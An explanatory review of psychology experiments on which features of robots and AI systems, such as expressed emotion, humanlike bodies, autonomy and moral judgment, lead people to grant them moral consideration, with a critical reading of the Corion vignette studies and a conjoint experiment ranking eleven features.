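# Which features of artificial entities lead people to grant them moral consideration

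## The question and the 2021 review of the literature

Artificial entities are robots, programs, simulations and other machines made by humans or other machines. People treat most of them as equipment. When a robot arm on a car assembly line wears out, its owner scraps it without anyone asking whether this wrongs the arm. But in 2010 the Japanese city of Nanto gave a household registry to Paro, a care robot shaped like a seal, as Harris and Anthis (2021) note in their literature review, *The Moral Consideration of Artificial Entities*. Part of the literature they review is about which features of a machine, or of the situation in which people meet it, lead people to respond to it as something they could wrong.

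Everyday cases suggest which features might matter but rarely isolate one. In February 2015 the robot maker Boston Dynamics published a video in which employees kicked its four-legged robot Spot to show that it could regain its balance. *The morality of abusing a robot* (Bartneck and Keijsers, 2020) reports that many commenters thought the kicks abusive and that the company has since added a disclaimer to its videos. In *Virtue and Vice in our relationship with robots*, the philosopher Robert Sparrow asks readers to imagine that the robot dog looked much more like a real one and could flinch, cower and cry out in pain. Sparrow thinks it is hard to avoid the intuition that a man who beats this dog does something reprehensible. But the example changes the dog's looks, movements and voice all at once, and any of these might produce the intuition.

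### Concern, patients and perceived minds

People give an entity moral consideration when they take its interests or welfare into account in judging what is right. A moral patient is an entity that others can wrong, and a moral agent is one that can do wrong. A newborn baby is a patient but not an agent. The moral circle is the set of entities that a person or a society thinks deserve moral consideration. Harris and Anthis use "moral consideration" as an umbrella term for debates about patients, the moral circle and rights, and add that it need not imply intrinsic moral value. For example, some of the scholars they cite defend kindness to robots largely for its effects on human character.

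Much of the psychology on this question builds on mind perception, the attribution of mental capacities to an entity, whether or not it has them. In *Dimensions of Mind Perception*, Heather Gray and colleagues (2007) asked people to compare the mental capacities of 13 characters and found that the answers varied along two dimensions. One is experience, the perceived capacity to feel, which includes hunger, fear, pain, rage and joy, as Science News reported at the time in *Two dimensions of mind perception*. The other is agency, which includes self-control, memory, planning, communication and thought. One of the characters was a robot, which people rated below adult humans on both dimensions, with the larger gap on experience, according to *Edible agents with perceptible minds*, a later study of how people regard a moving robot made of gelatin.

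The two dimensions matter because they appear to relate to different moral judgments. Akechi and colleagues (2018) studied 33 autistic and 45 non-autistic participants, and both groups rated robots above dogs and human infants in agency but close to rocks in experience. Blame rose with perceived agency, and moral consideration rose with perceived experience. If that pattern holds generally, a machine could become much cleverer without people giving it much more moral consideration. These are correlations, however, so they don't show whether giving a machine apparent feelings would change how people treat it.

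All of this concerns the descriptive question of what leads people to grant moral consideration. What would make a machine deserve it is a normative question, and philosophers disagree about the answer. Ladak's *What would qualify an artificial intelligence for moral standing?* (2023) reviews nine proposed criteria, including sentience (the capacity for positive and negative experiences), consciousness, cognition and social relations. Others cited by Harris and Anthis propose autonomy, rationality or the capacity for moral reasoning.

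The two questions can have different answers. People often avoid harming robots that they believe feel nothing, and they might also withhold concern from a system that they believed sentient, as *The Societal Response to Potentially Sentient AI* (2025) points out. The questions are least distinct for philosophers who take the social-relational view, on which moral consideration depends on how people actually relate to an entity. On Ladak's reading, even these philosophers ask people to reflect critically on those relations and do not simply endorse people's existing attitudes.

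### How Harris and Anthis worked

Jamie Harris and Jacy Reese Anthis wrote the review at the Sentience Institute, a research organisation that Anthis co-founded. The institute has a stake in the subject. When Harris and Anthis announced the paper, they called artificial sentience an important frontier for expanding the moral circle, partly because people could create such beings in vast numbers.

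In August and September 2020, the reviewers searched four databases (Scopus, Web of Science, ScienceDirect and the ACM Digital Library) and Google Scholar. Their ten search strings covered rights (such as "robot rights"), moral concern (such as "moral patient" or "moral circle" combined with words for machines) and suffering (such as "suffering subroutines"). They screened 2,692 items, including duplicates, and kept 294. They excluded works that discussed only whether machines can be moral agents, works that touched on the topic in passing, and newspaper pieces and blog posts.

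They then scored each author's position, where there was one, from 1 (argues forcefully against moral consideration) to 5 (argues forcefully for it). In the appendix, which the Sentience Institute published, Joanna Bryson received a 1. She is a computer scientist who holds that people could build AI systems that are moral patients but should not. Brian Tomasik received a 5 for arguing that present-day programs that learn from reward already have a very small but nonzero ethical importance. The 192 scored items had a mean of 3.8 and a standard deviation of 0.86. Harris and Anthis take this to mean that most of these scholars think some machines could deserve moral consideration one day, and perhaps do now.

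The average may be too high. A scholar who finds the subject absurd has little reason to write "robot rights" or "moral patient", and so never enters the sample. The search missed Bryson's article "Robots Should Be Slaves", which has 183 citations, because of its vocabulary. Bryson's view was still included through later papers, but the view of a scholar who had never used these terms would not have been. Computer scientists and engineers, who made up a tenth of the sample, averaged only 2.6. In the preprint of the review, Harris and Anthis also mention a possible bias in the other direction, since people who find an idea ridiculous may be more eager to write against it. Nobody has measured how far the two biases offset each other.

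Whatever its bias, the score reflects what scholars argue. Philosophers and lawyers wrote 131 of the 294 items, and psychologists wrote 20. Experiments on how people respond to machines generally have no score, because the researchers take no position on what machines deserve. The 3.8 therefore doesn't show how the public feels about robots, let alone which features of a robot affect those feelings.

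### The features on the list

The evidence on that last point occupies two sentences of the review. The first lists features. According to the studies that Harris and Anthis cite, people are more willing to grant moral consideration to artificial entities that:

- look humanlike
- have high emotional capacities
- have high mental capacities
- respond verbally when someone harms them
- seem to act autonomously

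The support for these entries is uneven. Verbal response and apparent autonomy each rest on one study with children. Freier (2008) used a video-game character that objected to an insult, and Chernyak and Gary (2016) used a robot dog. Harris and Anthis cite one paper, by Nijssen and colleagues (2019), for three of the five entries. They cite four papers for mental capacities, but in the Sentience Institute appendix they call the studies in one of them, by Piazza and colleagues (2014), "of low relevance". According to their summary of another, by Gray and Wegner (2012), people find machines with apparent feelings unsettling, which is different from thinking that one ought not to harm them.

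Harris and Anthis write that people grant more consideration when they are alone rather than in a group, when they have interacted with robots before, and when they have read information that favours robot rights, such as examples of non-human entities that already have legal personhood.

The claim about groups is doubtful. The study cited for it, Hall (2005), had eight users, and according to the appendix they seemed less willing to inflict pain on an animated character in a group than alone, which is the opposite of the claim. The finding on prior contact comes from Spence and colleagues (2018), who asked people to sign a petition on the subject and found that earlier experience with robots helped to predict who would sign. However, people who seek out robots may already have been better disposed towards them. The effect of information has firmer support from Lima and colleagues (2020),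 who gave people information designed to promote robot rights and found significant effects on their answers.

### Robots compared with humans

A feature can increase people's moral concern for a robot and still leave it far below their concern for a person. Harris and Anthis cite eight papers in which artificial entities received less moral consideration than humans. One of them, Bartneck and Hu's *Exploring the Abuse of Robots*, describes an experiment modelled on Stanley Milgram's obedience studies. Bartneck and Hu told participants to give electric shocks to a robot and found fewer concerns about abusing it than about abusing people. Sommer and colleagues (2019) showed videos to 126 children aged four to ten and found that the children gave robots less moral concern than living things but more than other nonliving things.

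The exception is the study by Bartneck and Keijsers. It used footage from Corridor Digital, a special-effects company that had filmed people tormenting an actor and then replaced the actor with a computer-generated copy of the humanoid robot Atlas. The two versions therefore show nearly identical kicks, insults and gunshots. Each participant watched 14 clips with either the human or the robot as victim and rated the behaviour on a seven-point scale from "forbidden" to "required". Among the 127 people in the main analysis, the mean rating was 2.40 for abuse of the human and 2.53 for abuse of the robot, a difference that chance could easily produce (p = 0.275).

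This is weaker evidence of equal treatment than it may seem, because failing to detect a difference among 127 people does not establish that there is none. When Bartneck and Keijsers restored the 39 participants they had excluded, most of them for finding the footage unrealistic, the gap widened, with scores of 2.41 against 2.61 (p = 0.076). Each participant also saw only one kind of victim, so none had to weigh a robot against a human.

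The scale also measures judgments of the act, and a viewer can condemn bullying for what it reveals about the bully without caring about the robot. Bartneck and Keijsers consider this explanation but prefer another, that participants saw the robot as humanlike, because participants did distinguish the robot from the human when the victim fought back. They rated the robot's retaliation less acceptable than the human's (2.99 against 3.74). But that is a judgment about the robot as an aggressor, and it does not establish why people disapproved when the robot was the victim. The eight papers on the other side are still better evidence about the baseline.

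### Why the list gives no ranking

A designer could not use the list to determine whether a humanlike face or a cry of pain does more to make people treat a robot gently, because the studies behind it share no common measure. Nijssen and colleagues looked at which entities people would sacrifice in a moral dilemma, while Freier asked children whether an insult was a moral violation. The size of an effect also depends on how strongly the experimenter varied the feature, so comparing a subtle change of face with a loud protest would not show which feature matters more. Standard questionnaires came late. Nomura and colleagues published a scale of moral concern for robots in 2019, and Banks and Bowman published a scale of perceived moral patiency in 2023, as *Alignment Is Not Enough* (2026) recounts.

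Counting papers would not help either, since the number of papers on a feature reflects what researchers chose to study. A list of positive findings also tends to omit null results. Briggs and colleagues (2014) found that a humanoid appearance did not significantly affect how people behaved towards a robot, and they suggested that a robot's actions matter more than its looks. Harris and Anthis cite that paper among studies of mind perception, but they do not qualify their sentence on humanlike appearance.

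It is harder still to tell how the features combine, because they tend to occur together and one may work through another. Gray and Wegner found that people attribute more capacity for pain and fear to a humanlike robot than to a mechanical-looking one. Appearance might therefore raise concern only because it makes the robot seem able to feel, in which case "humanlike appearance" and "emotional capacities" are partly the same cause. Two features might also strengthen or cancel each other's effects. Wallkötter and colleagues (2020) found something similar with mind perception. Online, describing a robot as having a mind and describing it as socially engaged each influenced how much mind people saw in it, but the effects did not replicate when the researchers combined the two in an experiment with a real robot. Only studies that vary several features together can separate these effects, as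 the conjoint experiments that later produced a ranking do.

### The gaps the authors named

Harris and Anthis acknowledged that they had little evidence to work with. Five papers had surveyed people on whether artificial entities might warrant moral consideration in the future, and agreement ranged from 9.4% to 70%. The low figure came from a Japanese survey that asked whether robots should have rights similar to those of fetuses or coma patients. The high figure came from members of the World Transhumanist Association, who were asked about robots that "think and feel like human beings" and pose no threat. Because the questions and samples differed so much, Harris and Anthis declined to infer a trend.

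The 2021 review called for surveys and focus groups on a far wider range of predictors, experiments on how different messages change attitudes, and analysis of the news stories and science fiction where most people encounter the subject. Much has been published since. A Google Scholar search for "robot rights" in July 2021, limited to that year, already returned 152 results. Yet *Mental Models of Autonomy and Sentience Shape Reactions to AI* (2025) still describes empirical work on the moral consideration of AI as relatively sparse and lagging behind work on whether AI systems can act rightly or wrongly.

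The last gap they named was the lack of connection to research on how people treat other groups of humans and other animals. One study they reviewed suggests what this connection could add. Fraune and colleagues (2017) put participants into competing teams of two humans and two robots each. People favoured humans over robots, but they favoured their own team even more strongly, and they preferred robot teammates to human opponents.

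## Experiments that change one or two features

In these experiments, researchers randomly assign participants to meet, or read about, different versions of a machine. This avoids the self-selection that may explain what Spence and colleagues found about prior contact with robots, because any differences in how the groups felt about robots beforehand are due to chance. If the groups' answers afterwards differ by more than chance would explain, the version of the machine must have caused the difference. When the versions are short written descriptions, the study is called a vignette experiment.

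Random assignment also helps to show which is cause and which is effect. People who think that a robot can feel tend to show more concern for it, but the concern could come first. *Psychological Perspectives Relevant to Artificial Sentience* (Pauketat, 2021) describes a study in which some people read that a scientist had intentionally abused a robot, and others that the scientist had done the job satisfactorily. Those who read about the abuse attributed more mind to the robot and a greater capacity to feel pain. The correlation that Akechi and colleagues found could therefore arise in either order, but an experiment that varies the robot's apparent feelings establishes which comes first.

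An experiment that varies only one or two features can't show how they compare with the others. For this reason, *Which Artificial Intelligences Do People Care About Most?* (2024) varied body, emotion, autonomy and other features in a single conjoint experiment.

### Early experiments with adults

Four of the studies behind the 2021 list illustrate the early evidence. In Nijssen and colleagues (2019), participants decided whether to put one individual at risk to save a group of injured people. The individual was a human, a humanlike robot or a clearly mechanical robot. A short story introduced the individual either neutrally or as having human attributes.

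Participants sacrificed the machine-like robot significantly more often than the humanlike robot or the human. The humanising story reduced their willingness to sacrifice the individual equally for all three. This equal effect complicates the usual reading of the study, because part of it may come simply from learning something about the victim while the injured people remain anonymous.

A second experiment varied the robot's feelings and agency separately in the story, and feelings had the larger effect. *Robot saved, people take the hit* (2019), a statement from LMU, the Munich university where one of the researchers works, reports that many participants were ready to sacrifice the injured humans to spare a robot with emotional qualities, but it gives no figure. The commentary *Caring About Robots* (2019) calls the larger effect of feelings sensible but adds that a larger effect of agency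 would have been about as easy to explain, since people react to signs of both.

Lee and colleagues (2019) described artificial entities as able or unable to feel, and as able or unable to think. Participants rated the entities that could not feel lower in patiency. Describing an entity as able to feel also affected how much agency people saw in it, whereas describing it as able to think had no significant effect on perceived patiency. But the follow-up paper defines patiency as "affective aptitude", which is close to the ability to feel, so the ratings may show little more than that participants believed the descriptions.

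In a follow-up, *Comparing Mind Perception in Strategic Exchanges*, Lee, Lucas and Gratch measured behaviour instead. They had people play the dictator game, in which one player decides how to divide a sum and the other has no say. Agents with emotional capacity received more. This is better evidence that apparent feelings change how people treat a machine, but sharing points or money with a program doesn't show that people think they could wrong it.

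### Early experiments with children

The other two studies were done with children. Freier (2008) had 60 eight- and nine-year-olds interact with an animated human character from the video game *Half-Life 2* and then watch a researcher insult it. For half of the children, the character protested that the insult harmed it and claimed rights of its own, while for the other half it did not respond. In interviews afterwards, 90% of the children who had seen the protest judged the insult a moral violation, compared with 47% of the others.

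This is a large effect for one short protest, but the protest both expressed harm and indicated to the children that the character had a claim against the person insulting it. A child could have learned the second point as a rule without thinking that the character felt anything. Later work on robots suggests that displayed distress affects adults too. In Radboud University's *Can you feel sorry for a robot?*, Marieke Wieringa reports that people feel guiltier about mistreating a robot that can pretend to be in emotional distress. Researchers have since studied the question in conversations with a chatbot that simulates suffering.

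Chernyak and Gary (2016) gave 80 children, aged five and seven, a robot dog to interact with. Some children heard that the dog moved on its own, and others heard that a person was steering it by remote control. Those who thought the dog was autonomous attributed more emotional and physical sentience to it, and were more likely to mention its desires and bodily states and to raise moral concerns about it. Because the children drew conclusions about what the dog felt from a description of only how it moved, the experiment can't show whether autonomy matters to children in its own right or only as a sign of feeling.

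Results from young children can't be assumed to apply to adults. Reinecke, Wilks and Bloom, in *Developmental changes in the perceived moral standing of robots*, studied 415 children and 156 adults and found that, on the whole, children thought robots had mental lives and moral standing. Older children tended to deny that robots could feel and granted them less moral standing. This fits the view that believing an entity can feel supports moral concern for it, but researchers cannot assign age, and older children differ from younger ones in many other ways.

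### Features that unsettle people

Gray and Wegner (2012) found that people can also be uneasy about a machine that seems to have feelings. In their first experiment, 130 students and members of the public saw a robot with either its humanlike face or only its mechanical parts visible, and those who saw the face found it more unnerving. How much people thought the robot could feel statistically accounted for this difference, but how much they thought it could plan and act did not. In another experiment, which kept the machine's appearance constant, people found a computer more unnerving when they read that it could feel hunger, fear and other emotions than when they read that it could only plan and act. Gray and Wegner propose that people regard feeling as essential to humans and fundamentally lacking in machines, so a machine that seems to feel violates their expectations.

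Later experiments have partly supported this account. *Uncanny Valley in Conversation?* (Jang, Lee and Song, 2026) cites vignette studies in which people rated robots with feelings as eerier than robots that only act. But it also cites a meta-regression, an analysis of why results differ across studies, in which appearance often affected eeriness more than described feelings did. When people could see the machine as well as read about it, the description had a negligible effect.

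An experiment by Jang and colleagues suggests that an AI's looks and apparent feelings have to match. In it, 193 students talked to a scripted AI counsellor that said nothing, a little or a lot about its own experiences and emotions. When the counsellor looked like a machine, intimacy was highest after a little self-disclosure and fell after a lot. When it looked human, evaluations generally rose with disclosure.

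The experiments above measured unease, intimacy or trust, so they don't show that eerie machines receive less moral consideration. Olivera-La Rosa (2018) proposed that the uncanny feeling narrows the moral circle, but that is a hypothesis.

Autonomy made children concerned for a robot dog, but it can also make people feel threatened. According to the summary in *Mental Models of Autonomy and Sentience Shape Reactions to AI*, when Złotowski and colleagues described a robot as autonomous, people perceived more threat to human safety, resources, identity and uniqueness. They also became more negative about robots as a whole and more willing to support a halt to robotics research.

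### Corion, with and without feelings

To find the effect of each feature, researchers need to vary autonomy and sentience separately and measure concern and threat in the same people. Janet Pauketat, Daniel Shank, Aikaterina Manoli and Jacy Reese Anthis did this in the four experiments that make up the rest of that paper. The participants were 2,702 US adults from the online platform Prolific. The researchers preregistered the experiments, meaning they recorded their hypotheses and plans in advance.

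Participants in both experiments read about Corion, a fictional "smart artificial assistant" that does calculations, solves problems and finds and summarises information. In Experiment 1, 254 people read seven statements and a short example that described Corion as either autonomous or not. The autonomous Corion turned itself on when a cool breeze came through the room, dropped its calculations and decided to read about wind and heat. The non-autonomous Corion stayed off until someone turned it on. In Experiment 2, a new group of 256 people read that Corion had either felt intense pleasure at the breeze and stayed happy for the rest of the day, or felt nothing. All participants then read about Corion's workday, in which the boss blamed Corion for a mistake and made it work overtime while its colleagues went home.

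Pauketat and colleagues measured moral consideration with two sets of questions, both answered on scales from 1 to 7. One set was about how robots and AIs should be treated, for example whether they deserve respect and whether it is wrong to damage them without their consent. The other was about whether considerations of fairness apply to them.

The paper reports many of its results as Cohen's *d*, the difference between two group averages divided by the standard deviation, which measures how widely individuals within the groups vary. For example, people in Experiment 1 rated the autonomous Corion's autonomy at 74.7 out of 100 and the other Corion's at 11.6. Dividing the difference of 63.1 by the standard deviation within the groups, about 19.8, gives a *d* of 3.2. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 a medium one and 0.8 a large one. Cohen's *d* allows comparisons between questions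 with different scales.

In Experiment 2, describing Corion as sentient raised perceived mind by *d* = 2.14. It raised moral consideration by only about 0.25. The effect on fairness was 0.26 (p = 0.036), and the effect on treatment was 0.24 and just missed statistical significance (p = 0.054). To put this differently, if one took a random person from each group, the one who had read about the sentient Corion would see more mind in it about 93% of the time, but would give more moral consideration only about 57% of the time, where 50% would mean no effect at all. (These percentages assume that the answers follow a bell curve.)

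Part of this gap probably arises because the questions about mind concerned Corion, while the moral questions concerned robots and AIs in general. A participant could be convinced that Corion feels pleasure and that mistreating it is wrong without changing their mind about other machines. The mind scale also included items such as "having feelings", so a participant who had just read about Corion's feelings could score high by accepting the description.

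Differences in wording may not fully explain the gap. In *Edible agents with perceptible minds*, 1,094 people watched two videos of the gelatin robot, which held a conversation in one and made baby-like sounds in the other. They saw more agency in the talking version and more experience in the babbling one. But how much mind they saw was not significantly related to their reluctance to eat the robot or the guilt they expected to feel, even though these questions were about the robot itself. A sweet made to be eaten is an unusual test case, and Nijssen and colleagues found that feelings did affect choices about a particular robot. Still, features that make a machine seem more minded may not increase concern to the same degree.

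### When Corion has both features

Experiments 1 and 2 did not fully separate the two features. People who read that Corion was sentient also saw it as much more autonomous (*d* = 1.64), and people who read that it was autonomous saw it as much more sentient (*d* = 1.30). In Experiments 3 and 4, each participant therefore read both whether Corion was autonomous and whether it was sentient, which reduced these effects to roughly *d* = 0.4 and *d* = 0.25.

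Experiment 4 is the better test of how the features combine. It had 1,451 participants, about twice as many as Experiment 3, and it dropped the explicit labels "autonomy" and "sentience", which might have clashed with what people already took the words to mean. On both moral measures, people who read that Corion had neither feature gave it less consideration than any other group did. Either feature alone raised the score, and having both added little. This interaction, meaning that the effect of one feature depends on whether the other is present, was significant for treatment (p = 0.003) and fairness (p = 0.001).

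Perhaps people need some sign that a machine is more than a tool, and a second sign adds little. But the group with neither feature read that Corion cannot ever turn itself on, has no moods or emotions and cannot perceive the world. These emphatic denials may partly explain the low score. Without a group that read nothing about either feature, we cannot tell how much the positive descriptions raised concern and how much the negative ones lowered it.

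### Whether sentience matters more than autonomy

Pauketat and colleagues conclude that sentience affects reactions more than autonomy does. They pooled 42 effects from the four experiments and found an average *d* of 0.90 for sentience and 0.70 for autonomy. These averages cover seven outcomes, including perceived mind, perceived threat, support for bans on advanced AI, perceived autonomy and perceived sentience. The last two mainly check whether people took in the description. The difference remained when the researchers left them out, but the averages still combined moral consideration with perceived mind, on which sentience has a very large effect.

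The effects on moral consideration alone look different. The paper gives Cohen's *d* for Experiments 1 and 2, and the values below for Experiments 3 and 4 were converted from its other test statistics.

| Experiment | Participants | Autonomy, treatment | Autonomy, fairness | Sentience, treatment | Sentience, fairness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 254 | 0.44 | 0.33 | not varied | not varied |
| 2 | 256 | not varied | not varied | 0.24 | 0.26 |
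| 3 | 741 | 0.22 | 0.14 | 0.41 | 0.26 |
| 4 | 1,451 | 0.24 | 0.18 | 0.28 | 0.24 |

Autonomy had the larger effect in the experiments that varied only one feature, although this compares two separate samples. Sentience had a clearly larger effect in Experiment 3, where the effect of autonomy on fairness fell just short of significance (p = 0.060). The two effects were close in Experiment 4, the largest experiment. The averages, weighted by sample size, are about 0.28 for sentience and 0.22 for autonomy, a difference that chance could easily produce.

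It is therefore reasonable to think sentience matters at least as much as autonomy for moral consideration, but these experiments don't establish that it matters more. They also don't show that people see the two as entirely distinct. In a pilot study, 100 people ranked the capacities that go with sentience. Their answers centred on feelings such as pain and pleasure but also included free will, which they associated with autonomy too.

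Autonomy and sentience differ more clearly in whether they make AI seem dangerous. Autonomy increased the perceived harmfulness of AI in all three experiments that varied it, though the effect was small in Experiment 1 (*d* = 0.28) and smaller in Experiment 4 (about 0.1). Sentience increased it in Experiment 2 but not in Experiments 3 or 4. Pauketat and colleagues suggest that the sentient Corion in Experiment 2 seemed threatening because people assumed it was also autonomous, which would explain why the effect disappeared once the description specified whether it was.

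Autonomy did not increase support for bans on advanced AI in any of the experiments, whereas Złotowski and colleagues had found that it increased support for halting robotics research. The studies asked about different policies. One of the Corion questions, for example, was about a global ban on developing "AI-enhanced humans", which has little to do with an office assistant that turns itself on.

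Autonomy thus raised both moral consideration and perceived threat. The same person can think it wrong to damage a machine and also fear what it might do. But these results are group averages, so autonomy may instead have made some participants more protective and others more afraid.

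## Experiments that compare many features at once

In a conjoint experiment, people choose between descriptions, called profiles, whose features vary at random. The method suits the problem of ranking the features, which the 2021 review left open, because participants judge every feature by the same question, which puts the effects on one scale.

Ali Ladak, Jamie Harris and Jacy Reese Anthis compared 11 features of artificial entities in an experiment reported in *Which Artificial Intelligences Do People Care About Most?* Seven came from earlier research and four from a pretest in which people recruited online rated the importance of 24 features. Cooperation scored highest in the pretest, followed by moral judgment. The researchers described the features as outward behaviour, for example "expresses emotions" rather than "feels emotions", because some people think that machines can't feel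 anything. So unlike the Corion experiments, this one did not test sentience itself.

### Thirteen choices between two beings

The participants were 1,163 US residents recruited through Prolific. Each saw 13 pairs of "artificial beings", described side by side in a table, and chose the one in each pair that they thought it would be more morally wrong to harm. Each participant saw only seven of the 11 features, the same seven in every pair, with levels that varied at random.

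In one pair, both beings were highly autonomous and somewhat intelligent. The first had a robot-like body, cooperated with humans to a great extent, made no moral judgments, ran a somewhat complex program and was a subject of scientific experiments. The second had a human-like body, cooperated only somewhat, made some moral judgments, ran a simple program and served as a social companion. Someone would pick the first if they cared most about cooperation, or the second if they cared most about appearance. Half the participants finished the survey in under nine minutes, so they averaged at most 40 seconds per pair.

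Because the two beings differ in several ways, it takes many answers to isolate the effect of any one feature. The participants judged 30,238 descriptions in total, about 19,000 for each feature, which is enough to do this.

### How large the effects were

The standard measure is the average marginal component effect, which is the change in the chance that people choose a profile when one of its features changes from a baseline level to another level. This change is averaged over the other features and, as Molitor, Gosciak and Lindon (2026) point out in *Anytime-Valid Inference in Conjoint Experiments*, over participants and the randomly drawn rival profiles.

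Because the levels are assigned at random, subtraction is enough to estimate a level's effect. The published results imply that people chose about 62% of the beings that made moral judgments to a great extent, 50% of those that did so somewhat and 38% of those that did not do so at all. The effect of the highest level compared with the lowest is 62% minus 38%, or 23.7 percentage points before rounding.

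| Feature | Middle level | Highest level | 95% confidence interval for highest level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moral judgment | 11.3 | 23.7 | 21.3 to 26.1 |
| Emotion expression | 10.1 | 22.1 | 19.8 to 24.4 |
| Emotion recognition | 10.9 | 18.4 | 16.2 to 20.6 |
| Cooperation | 9.9 | 17.6 | 15.3 to 19.8 |
| Body | 6.6 | 15.9 | 13.5 to 18.4 |
| Damage avoidance | 6.7 | 12.2 | 9.9 to 14.5 |
| Language | 7.0 | 11.3 | 9.3 to 13.3 |
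| Autonomy | 6.2 | 10.6 | 8.4 to 12.8 |
| Complexity | 5.5 | 9.1 | 7.1 to 11.2 |

All effects are in percentage points. For most features, the levels were "not at all" (the baseline), "somewhat" and "to a great extent". For the body, they were no physical body, a robot-like body and a human-like body.

Intelligence is not in the table because it had only two levels, "somewhat" and "to a great extent". The researchers left out "not at all" because they thought a being with no intelligence could hardly have many of the other features. Moving intelligence from "somewhat" to "to a great extent" added 8.4 points. The same step added 12.4 points for moral judgment, 7.7 for cooperation and 4.4 for autonomy, so intelligence probably belongs near the middle of the ranking.

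The being's purpose also mattered. People were less likely to choose beings that worked for a business (−9.9 points), provided entertainment (−11.5) or served as subjects of scientific experiments (−8.2) than to choose social companions.

Some of the order in the table could be due to chance. The effects of moral judgment and emotion expression did not differ significantly (p = 0.346). Emotion recognition, cooperation and a human-like body formed a middle group. The remaining features had weaker effects that were mostly too close together to rank.

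Expressed emotion had about twice the effect of autonomy, whereas the Corion experiments found that sentience and autonomy had similar effects on moral consideration. These results are compatible because an entity can express emotions without having them. The method may also matter, because people have to weigh features against each other when they choose between two beings but not when they read about a single assistant.

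### A human-like body or expressed emotion

Having a human-like body rather than no body raises a being's chance of being chosen by 15.9 points, and expressing emotion to a great extent rather than never raises it by 22.1. If the two effects don't depend on each other, people would choose a highly expressive being with no body about 6 points more often than an unexpressive being with a human-like body, when each faces randomly drawn rivals.

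The experiment measured both effects against rivals with all sorts of bodies and emotions, so the expressive being would not necessarily win 56% of direct contests with the humanlike one. Bansak, Hainmueller and colleagues (2022) warn against a similar confusion in voting research in *Using Conjoint Experiments to Analyze Election Outcomes*. They add that a positive effect does not show that most people prefer the feature, because the measure also reflects how strongly people care about it.

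The average effect and the majority's choice can favor different features. In a hypothetical experiment, beings vary only in whether they have a human-like body and whether they express emotion. Of 100 people, 60 choose by body and use emotion only to break ties, while 40 choose by emotion alone. Anyone who still can't decide tosses a coin. On average, expressing emotion raises a being's chance of being chosen by 35 percentage points and having a human-like body raises it by 30, because emotion has some influence on everyone. Yet 60% of these people would choose a human-like being that doesn't express emotion over an expressive one without a human-like body.

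Researchers also dispute whether the measure captures preferences at all. Ganter (2021), in *Identification of Preferences in Forced-Choice Conjoint Experiments*, argues that it generally mixes them with unrelated effects of how the profiles are composed. The size of the effects also depends on the design. Ladak, Harris and Anthis drew the levels so that the two beings differed on a three-level feature in 80% of pairs, rather than the 67% that independent draws would have given. When the beings differ more often, the effects are larger even if nobody's preferences change. The broad order of the features is therefore more informative than the exact percentages.

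### Perceived feeling and human-likeness

Research on mind perception suggests that people care about machines to the extent that they think machines can feel. If so, signs of feeling should have the largest effects. Expressed emotion fits this prediction well, but damage avoidance fits poorly, because it looks like a sign of pain yet had only about half the effect of expressed emotion. Moral judgment also fits poorly, because the 2007 study of mind perception classed morality under agency rather than the capacity to feel.

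Participants in the conjoint experiment may not have taken damage avoidance as a sign of pain. A robot vacuum cleaner, for example, avoids damage by stopping at the top of the stairs but doesn't seem to feel anything. Participants may also have inferred feelings from good conduct. Swiderska and Küster (2020) found that people attributed more capacity for experience to robots with benevolent intentions than to robots with neutral or malevolent ones. The conjoint experiment did not measure what participants thought each being could feel, so it can't test either possibility.

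Other evidence suggests that perceived feeling explains only part of why people grant moral consideration. In *Robots, Chatbots, Self-Driving Cars* (2025), people rated 14 AI systems and 12 other entities. Ratings of experience and moral patiency were positively correlated, but people rated the AI systems higher on patiency than on experience. Some of that gap could come from the wording of the two scales.

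In *Features of Moral Consideration for Artificial Entities*, an earlier working paper on the same data, Ladak, Harris and Anthis favoured human-likeness as the explanation. They drew on research into dehumanisation, which distinguishes traits that set humans apart from other animals, such as language and higher reasoning, from traits that people regard as basic to human nature, such as emotion and warmth. Denying people emotion and warmth likens them to machines, so a machine that shows these traits should gain a lot of consideration, and one that has language or a complex program should gain less.

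This matches much of the table. Of the ten features that Ladak and colleagues classified, five had effects that supported only the human-likeness account, none supported only the mind-perception account, four supported both, and one, damage avoidance, supported neither.

However, the count depends on some debatable choices. Moral judgment could be classed as a higher capacity that sets humans apart, and its effect should then have been fairly small. Ladak and colleagues acknowledged this but grouped moral judgment with the desire to do good, which belongs with warmth. Because the account could have fit either a small effect or a larger one, the observed effect gives it little support.

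Their argument about the body is stronger but also incomplete. They reasoned that since the descriptions already gave information about the being's mind, a human-like body matters in itself. But each participant saw only seven features, so about 40% of those who read about the body read nothing about expressed emotion. The descriptions also left out whether a being could feel pain, and people might assume that one with a human-like body could.

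### Good intentions

In the published version, the same researchers instead emphasize prosociality, or how an AI gets along with people. This group includes four of the five features with the largest effects (moral judgment, emotion expression, emotion recognition and cooperation). The researchers propose that people see AI as a threat to their resources, identity and even survival, and so give moral consideration to machines that seem well-intentioned. They treat the effect of the human-like body separately, as a possible bias towards things that look like us.

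Apparent good intentions are a natural explanation for the effects of moral judgment and cooperation, but a less convincing one for the effects of expressing and recognising emotions. The descriptions did not specify which emotions a being expressed, so they could have included rage. A being could also use its ability to recognise emotions to deceive people rather than care for them. If good intentions were the main cause, one would expect cooperation with humans to matter at least as much as expressed emotion, but its effect was smaller.

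If the proposal about threat is right, good intentions should matter more in a being that acts without human control than in one that people can easily restrain. But Ladak and colleagues tested whether the effect of any feature depended on the level of another and found no systematic evidence that it did. This counts somewhat against the proposal, though such dependencies are harder to detect than main effects, and reading the word "autonomously" in a table may not have made participants feel threatened.

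The experiment also cannot show that good intentions matter especially for machines, because participants were not asked to judge people or animals. The working paper cites studies in which people gave harmful entities less moral consideration than harmless ones. Participants may simply have thought it worse to harm someone good, as they might with human victims.

The numbers were the same in both versions of the paper, so the change of emphasis reflects a judgment about theory. Later researchers have not chosen between the two readings. *Mental Models of Autonomy and Sentience Shape Reactions to AI* cites the experiment as evidence that human-likeness, prosociality and autonomy all increase concern. Expressed emotion may well increase moral consideration mainly by making a being seem able to feel, and moral judgment mainly by making it seem well-intentioned. An experiment could test this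 by also measuring how much feeling, human-likeness and threat people perceive in each being.

### What the choices leave open

Participants had to choose one being from every pair, even if they thought that harming either would be fine. The effects therefore measure relative concern, not its absolute level. After the choices, the researchers asked whether it could ever be wrong to harm an artificial being. According to the working paper, those who said it never could be responded to the features in much the same way as everyone else. The ranking of features therefore seems to hold for both groups, but large effects can come from people who have no moral concern for machines.

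The description of Corion's sentience changed ratings only slightly, but a description with such a small effect on ratings can still determine which of two similar beings people choose.

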